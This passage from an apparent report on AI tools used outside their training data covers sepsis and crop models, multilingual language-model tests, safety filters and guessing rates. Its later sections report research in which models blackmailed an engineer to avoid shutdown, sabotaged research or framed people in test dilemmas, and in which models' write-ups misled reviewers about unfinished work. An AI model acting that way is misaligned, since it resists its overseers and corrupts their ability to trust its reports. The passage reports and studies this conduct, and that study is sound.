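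Another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, does seem to have worked outside the hospital that built it. Duke University Hospital developed it for its emergency department, and Valan and colleagues later tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, describes the model's performance across health systems as strong but says such results remain uncommon.

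### A crop model on three continents

The crop-mapping test is the closest parallel to using a species identification tool from further north in the Neotropics. Prithvi-EO-2.0 is a foundation model that NASA and IBM trained on satellite images from around the world. Its developers fine-tuned a version on about 5,000 labelled samples, all from the United States, to sort each patch of land into 13 classes such as corn, cotton, forest and open water. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) applied this version unchanged to 37 areas in 12 countries and compared its maps with existing regional ones. Seven of the areas are in South America, in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Peru, and all seven are in the Neotropics.

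| Region | Areas | Overall accuracy | Macro F1 | Overall accuracy with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 64.6% | 0.336 | 66.6% |
| South America | 7 | 55.2% | 0.188 | 66.3% |
| Canada | 9 | 45.7% | 0.162 | 64.9% |
| Europe | 9 | 40.2% | 0.245 | 44.2% |

Kolluru and colleagues say that overall accuracy declined with distance from the American training data. They can't mean geographic distance, since the model did worse in neighbouring Canada than in South America. Accuracy also varied more within the United States, from 84% around Kearney, Nebraska, to below 46% in parts of Texas, than between the regional averages.

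Europe ranks second and Canada last on macro F1, which weights all classes equally. This is because a few kinds of land cover dominate the Canadian scenes, while the European scenes have a more even mix. An official choosing between two regions for a first trial would pick differently depending on which column of the table they saw.

The last column shows the gains that Kolluru and colleagues report from merging the classes the model confused most often: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other". Merging classes can't lower overall accuracy, but here it almost closed the gaps between the United States, South America and Canada, which suggests that a few confusions caused most of those losses. Macro F1 also rose in all 37 areas, from 0.244 to 0.313 on average. Like SpeciesNet's "cat family", the merged labels are less specific, so a map that uses them can't be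 used to count alfalfa fields.

Merging hardly improved the score for Europe. That score may be low partly because the reference map agrees with ground data only about 80% of the time, so even a perfect model would have been marked wrong in places.

### Maps from the wrong season

The model looks at three satellite images of the same land, taken weeks or months apart, because crops differ mainly in when they green up and ripen. At eight sites, Kolluru and colleagues made one map from images taken in the local growing season and another from images taken partly or wholly outside it. These are five of the eight, with the in-season figure first:

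| Site | Accuracy | Average confidence score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84% → 36% | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76% → 10% | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69% → 43% | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 43% → 19% | 0.62 → 0.61 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56% → 53% | 0.59 → 0.56 | 1.14 → 1.32 |

In Nebraska, the off-season map labelled 39% of the area "other" with an average confidence of 0.77, and all of those labels were wrong. Classes that look distinctive on any date, such as open water, were still mostly mapped correctly.

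The entropy column comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model 20 times with random parts of its last stage switched off and averages the outputs. Entropy is high when the averaged probability is spread over many classes. It rose at all eight sites, and Kolluru and colleagues recommend it as a warning in place of the ordinary score. The ordinary score also fell at all eight sites, but by much less than accuracy did.

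Entropy also looks less useful for someone who has only one map. The off-season map of Urbana, which was 10% correct, had an entropy of 1.24. An in-season map of Dimmitt, Texas, which was 46% correct, had 1.26, and the off-season French map, which was 53% correct, had 1.32. No entropy cut-off would reject the Urbana map and keep the other two. Monte Carlo dropout was one of the nine methods Bernhardt and colleagues tested, and it didn't consistently beat softmax there either.

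Choosing the right image dates recovers the accuracy lost to bad timing without retraining the model. In-season maps were most accurate, at about 60%, when the images were some 75 days apart, and accuracy fell to 49% when they were 15 days apart. Choosing the dates requires only a local crop calendar, which takes much less effort to obtain than labels. Kolluru and colleagues cite a review estimating that adapting a crop model to a new region takes roughly 3,000 labelled samples per class.

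They also say that bad timing explains much of the decline between continents, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Kearney and Urbana have the same accuracy in the regional comparison as in their in-season maps, so the regional comparison seems to have already used well-timed images at those sites. The well-timed Romanian map was still only 43% accurate. Bad timing can clearly ruin a map, but it doesn't fully explain the European results.

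### The four marks in each case

| Case | Falls where training data are thin | Average hides it | Scores stay high | Only local labels reveal it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia models at the other large hospital | Not clearly | Yes | In one direction only | Yes | Labelled X-rays from other hospitals |
| First Epic sepsis model | No | Yes | Not clear | Partly | Nurses' complaints, then labelled hospital records |
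| Crop model outside the United States | Yes, but unevenly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Comparison with regional crop maps |
| Pneumonia model with balanced training, at Indiana | No fall | No | Not clear | No error to reveal | – |

The link with thin data is the weakest of the four. Mount Sinai had more than ten times as many pneumonia cases as the NIH, but its model lost at least as much performance when used elsewhere. Epic's first model did worse at hospitals that had more sepsis, and so more examples of it. In both cases the kind of patient, the equipment or the way staff recorded the illness mattered more than the number of examples. Only the crop model resembles the usual account of species tools. All its labels came from one country and its average accuracy was lower elsewhere, but merging three pairs of classes closed most of the gap with South America.

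In every case where performance fell, an average was misleading, though it did not always hide a loss. The pneumonia model's pooled score was better than its score at either hospital. The crop model's overall accuracy did not show how badly it did on less common classes in Canada.

People could notice some failures before anyone had labels. A farmer in Illinois would know that a map showing 28% of the land as fallow was wrong, and anyone can tell from the dates that the images come from the wrong months. Nurses noticed the many sepsis alerts because they had to answer them. But the Epic model produced no alert for the patients it missed, just as BirdNET produces no detection for the calls it misses, and the Michigan team found those patients only by going through every patient's records.

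## Language models and safety filters used away from their training data

A language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini learns from very large amounts of text and writes replies to what people type. Unlike BirdNET or the pneumonia models, it has no fixed list of answers, and companies offer the same model almost everywhere. But most of its training text comes from a few languages. English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl, a public web archive often used for training, while Fijian makes up about 0.0001%. Someone who writes to a language model in Fijian is in much the same position as an ecologist working in a forest that supplied few of BirdNET's training recordings, and the same four-mark test applies.

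### Languages with little written text

Testing a model in Quechua would normally take people who read Quechua. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, avoid this with a round trip. The model translates an English sentence into another language and then translates its own version back into English. Three judge models from different companies compare the two English sentences and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. The team rescales the average rating so that it runs from 0 to 1:

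score = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4

One study tested 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, on the same English sentences in 29 other languages. To check the judges, three professional linguists rated 300 of the round-trip translations. The linguists' average ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the judges' ratings, and the agreement was just as good for languages with little text.

Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88 and French 0.87, while Guarani scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. On the judges' scale, that is about 4.5 out of 5 for German and 2.2 for Quechua. Quechua and Guarani are South American languages with millions of speakers each. These scores come from the hardest half of the sentences, so the models would probably do better on everyday requests.

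The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl is 0.86, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages. German's share is about 60,000 times Fijian's, and the gap between their scores averages 0.12 for each tenfold difference in text. Udandarao and colleagues found the same kind of steady gain for each tenfold increase in pictures.

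Maltese is the main exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl in the test. Burkert and colleagues suggest that this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which produces carefully translated documents and funds language technology. If they are right, a modest amount of good data could also make up for a great deal of missing web text in other languages with few pages online.

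The gap is shrinking. These are the team's trend figures for the oldest and newest models in the test:

| Languages | Oldest models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with the most text and support | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Ten with the least | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Gap | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The gap closed by almost a third in about two years. Part of that is a ceiling effect, because languages like German had little room to improve, but a rise from 0.33 to 0.51 is still a real gain. The starting point is uncertain, since few of the models came out before 2025. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the ten languages with the least text, so weaker models account for much of the remaining average gap. Those ten languages include Tagalog, which has about 80 million speakers, so a score of 0.74 for the group doesn't imply the same score for Quechua.

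More recent tests also show that the gap persists and varies by model. *LoWAgent* (2026) measures how well models operate websites when the instructions are in one of five languages with little text. Most models did worse than in English, usually with the largest drops in Amharic, an Ethiopian language. Models sold only as a service, including GPT-6, lost less than models that anyone can download. *MGAL* (2026), a test on long documents, reports that the large downloadable models match the commercial ones in languages with plenty of text but fall behind in the others. A clinic that compared a commercial model with a downloadable one in Spanish might find no difference, choose the downloadable one because it is free, and get much worse results in Quechua.

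Round-trip translation can also hide errors. If a model used the Quechua word for "fox" to mean "puma" in both directions, the English sentence would come back intact, but a Quechua reader would read about a fox. *Left Behind* (2026) reports a similar, real failure. It collected 2,000 answers from several models in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, and the models scored 14 to 17 points higher in English than in the other two languages. The one model designed to cover many languages did worst because it replied in a related but wrong language, much as a classifier might give an unlisted antbird the name of a listed relative. A Kazakh reader would notice the mistake immediately, but a developer who reads only English might not.

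### What a multilingual average measures

Developers usually report one score for many languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) that the usual tests behind these scores hardly measure language ability. They examined two of these tests, MT-AIME24 (translated competition maths problems) and INCLUDE (exam questions from many countries). They compared six versions of three models on these tests, on English tests of the same skills, and on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

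| Multilingual test | Correlation with an English test of the same skill | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | 0.83 | −0.26 |

The models that did best at maths in English also did best at maths in other languages, but users did not prefer them. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers to the French, Russian and Thai maths problems and found that all of them came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question. A developer could therefore raise a "multilingual" score by making a model better at maths.

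Six versions of three models are a small sample, and none of these correlations is precise. Skorobogat and colleagues also find that scores on their own round-trip test closely follow users' ratings (correlation 0.94), but the ratings cover only seven widely spoken languages, so this doesn't establish that the test works for languages with little text. Leading downloadable models scored above 88 out of 100 on the test in widely spoken languages and below 50 in the languages with the least text. Anything under 80 should go to a human reviewer. Each passage passed through four languages before returning to English, so errors accumulated, and the drop is probably larger than a user of one language would see.

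Even on a good test, an average score can hide poor performance in rarely used languages. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.85 in the languages that make up 98% of its conversations and 0.30 in the languages that make up the other 2%. Its average is 0.84. Raising the lower score to 0.74 would add less than 0.01 to the average, so a company that tracked only the average would have almost no reason to make that improvement.

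### Filters for harmful content

Many companies run a second model alongside the main one to flag harmful messages. These safety filters are more like species identification tools than chatbots are, because they sort each message into a few categories, and researchers can measure their precision and recall.

The language lists of safety filters have grown quickly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes one recent filter that covers 17 languages and another that covers 119, and notes that their training data in languages other than English rely heavily on machine translation of English examples. Like close-up recordings of a single bird, translated examples are tidy and correctly labelled, but people rarely write that way, and the examples lack local slang, spelling and references. The translations are also likely to be worst in the languages with the least text, if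 the models that produce them are like the ones Burkert and colleagues tested. A language's inclusion on a filter's list may therefore be little evidence that the filter works well in it, as with the birds on BirdNET's list.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests safety filters against rules written for African settings. Every family of filters scored highest in English, where the best reached an F1 of 98.56 out of 100. The paper calls English results a "deceptive ceiling" for languages with less text. A team that tested a filter only in English could wrongly conclude that it was nearly finished.

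Testing language by language may still be too coarse. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of Mandarin as used in Taiwan, notes that earlier work usually gives one result for a whole language, although the same word can mean different things in different places. Spanish words also vary in meaning by place, so a single score for Spanish would not show whether a filter handles messages from Lima as well as messages from Madrid.

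The evidence is mixed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied how reliably chatbots refuse harmful requests without a separate filter. They collected 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations in 10 languages. They expected safety to be worst in the languages with little text, but 22 of the configurations were less safe in English. Native speakers confirmed that some of the most extreme results came from badly translated test questions. So the first mark, a fall in performance where data are scarce, holds for many models but far from all, and part of any measured gap may come from the test.

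A related result suggests that such models tend to miss errors more often than they reject correct text. Burkert and colleagues also asked their models whether sentences were grammatical. Linguists had written the sentences to test features that English lacks, and the team kept the ones that fooled existing models. On average, the models caught 44% of the errors and correctly passed 54% of the good sentences, which is no better than guessing. The same models did well on ordinary mistakes. Burkert and colleagues raise the same concern about content moderation outside English. Grammar is a different task, so this is weak evidence about filters, but if filters err in the same direction, the harmful messages they miss will not appear in their logs.

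Unlike misidentified animals, people affected by a safety filter's errors can complain. The reader of an abusive message knows that the filter missed it, and the writer of a harmless message knows that it was blocked. Whether their complaints reach anyone who can act on them depends partly on whether the company employs people who read the users' language.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

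A language model can respond to a question it can't answer in a way that no species classifier can. It can say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they do so with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

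The rates below come from two of the company's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) from October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) from November:

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

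The companies' models differ less in knowledge than in these rates. GPT-6.2 Astra is the second most accurate model on the same questions, after Claude Fable 5.2. The rates seem to depend mostly on how readily a model answers. This works much like the threshold on a species tool, except that the developer sets it through training and the user can't see it. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks of each other, and the rate nearly tripled from one to the other.

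An invented example shows what this means for users. Suppose that each model gets 100 questions. Model A answers 65 correctly and has a guessing rate of 59%, while Model B answers 50 correctly and has a rate of 4%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 2 |
| Declined | 14 | 48 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 76% | 96% |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but a person who can't check the answers is better off with Model B. The guessing rate is also not useful on its own, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

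Overall rankings give this little weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and not guessing for 5%. If the index simply takes 100 minus the guessing rate, the difference between guessing rates of 59% and 4% is worth 2.75 points, on a scale where the leading models score about 60. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second overall, on an average that hides both the errors and the missing warning.

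These figures don't show whether models guess more where they have little training data. The published rates combine questions on many topics, so a model might decline most questions about France that it can't answer and guess at most of those about Paraguay, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers to harmful requests were more uncertain in languages with little text. That uncertainty could warn users, but if it shows only as different answers to the same request, a person who asks once won't see it.

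### Training a model to behave well

Safety training for language models can also fail to carry over to kinds of situations that it left out. Anthropic researchers found that models from several companies sometimes did serious wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mostly to a gap in the training data for the Claude 4 models. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the dilemmas Claude was acting as an agent with tools, and the behaviour it had learned in conversations did not carry over.

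The team tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose the unethical option in test dilemmas, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training size is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
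| The same, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on cases like the test appears to succeed in the first four rows, but it did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after such training, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. An ecologist who tuned a classifier on the ten cameras used to test it would run the same risk.

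The advice examples in the last row differ greatly from the test, because the person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them. Training on them worked as well on the test with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model had the best overall result for misbehaviour on an older version of the audit. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

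Other broad training, which combined documents about Claude's constitution with stories about AIs that behave admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also reduced misbehaviour, even though Claude had no reason to use the tools in those conversations. Similarly, in the Borneo result, more varied pictures helped a classifier in unfamiliar forest.

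These are one company's experiments on its own older models, and the company also designed the audits. They show that broad training can carry over, but not how far. Lindsey (2026), whose team at the same company studies what happens inside Claude, was more cautious seven months later, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that carried over and found that the most obvious one did not.

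### Where the comparison with species tools is strained

An expert who knows the great tinamou can usually tell whether a recording contains one, but essays and software are harder to mark right or wrong. Even in Burkert and colleagues' narrow task of judging whether two English sentences mean the same, the three linguists gave the same rating only 51% of the time, and were within one point of each other 79% of the time. Longer work is harder to judge. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes models whose write-ups convinced reviewers, often other AI models, that they had finished work they hadn't. This sometimes happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. BirdNET doesn't write arguments for its misidentifications. For open-ended work, then, the fourth mark is too optimistic,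 because a local check may fail to reveal the error.

Safety filters sometimes can't be checked against an agreed answer. People in one town may disagree about whether a joke is abusive, and collecting more labels from them will measure the disagreement without resolving it. Ecologists also disagree about faint animal calls, but a better recording could settle the matter. A filter that performs worse in a new country may be misclassifying text because of the language, or it may be applying rules that people there don't share. More local text would help with the first problem, but the second requires deciding who should write the rules.

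Safety filters also differ from species classifiers in that some people look for their weak points. A random sample of BirdNET's detections gives a fair estimate of how accurate the rest are, but a random sample of ordinary messages doesn't show how well a filter handles people trying to get past it. Those people can exploit a small gap in one language, so it can matter far more than the number of people who write in that language would suggest. The comparison with species tools therefore understates the danger of silent failures in safety filters.

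A language model's reply can include a warning that its Guarani is poor, a question about what a word means, or a suggestion to see a doctor. This would be a better warning than a confidence score, because the user needs no threshold to understand it. Gemini 4 Argon guessed at only 4% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, which is evidence that developers can train a model to decline to answer instead of guessing. But fluent writing can mislead readers who take it as a sign of competence, as much as a high score on a wrong species name would. Burkert and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a Finnish paragraph like a native speaker and then accepts a Finnish sentence with a mistake that a child would catch.

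### Averages and places nobody measured

The comparison is strongest where a company or agency relies on an average to predict performance somewhere it never tested. This applies to any kind of output. Tabak and colleagues' 97% is a weak guide to performance in Missouri, as is an English F1 of 98.56 to a filter's performance in an African language, or a blackmail rate near zero to Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in other situations.

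A test in the new setting can be small. Before a health service in Paraguay offered a chatbot in Guarani, it could ask two or three speakers to check 50 answers to typical questions. As with bird detections, 50 checks would be enough to expose a model that was wrong half the time or kept replying in the wrong language. The speakers would also be checking the Guarani text that patients receive, which can't be done by translating through English. They would probably miss rare but dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose in one answer out of 500.

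Most languages lack even a rough test. The newer of the two filters covers 119 languages, while M-GATE tests 30. Burkert and colleagues chose only languages with a settled written standard and an institution that maintains it. They left out Kurdish, for example, because it has two competing standards and two alphabets, and they describe Quechua and Guarani as borderline. Languages that fail these conditions probably have less text and funding than those that meet them. The newest models averaged 0.51 on the ten tested languages with the least text, so they would probably score lower on the languages the test leaves out.
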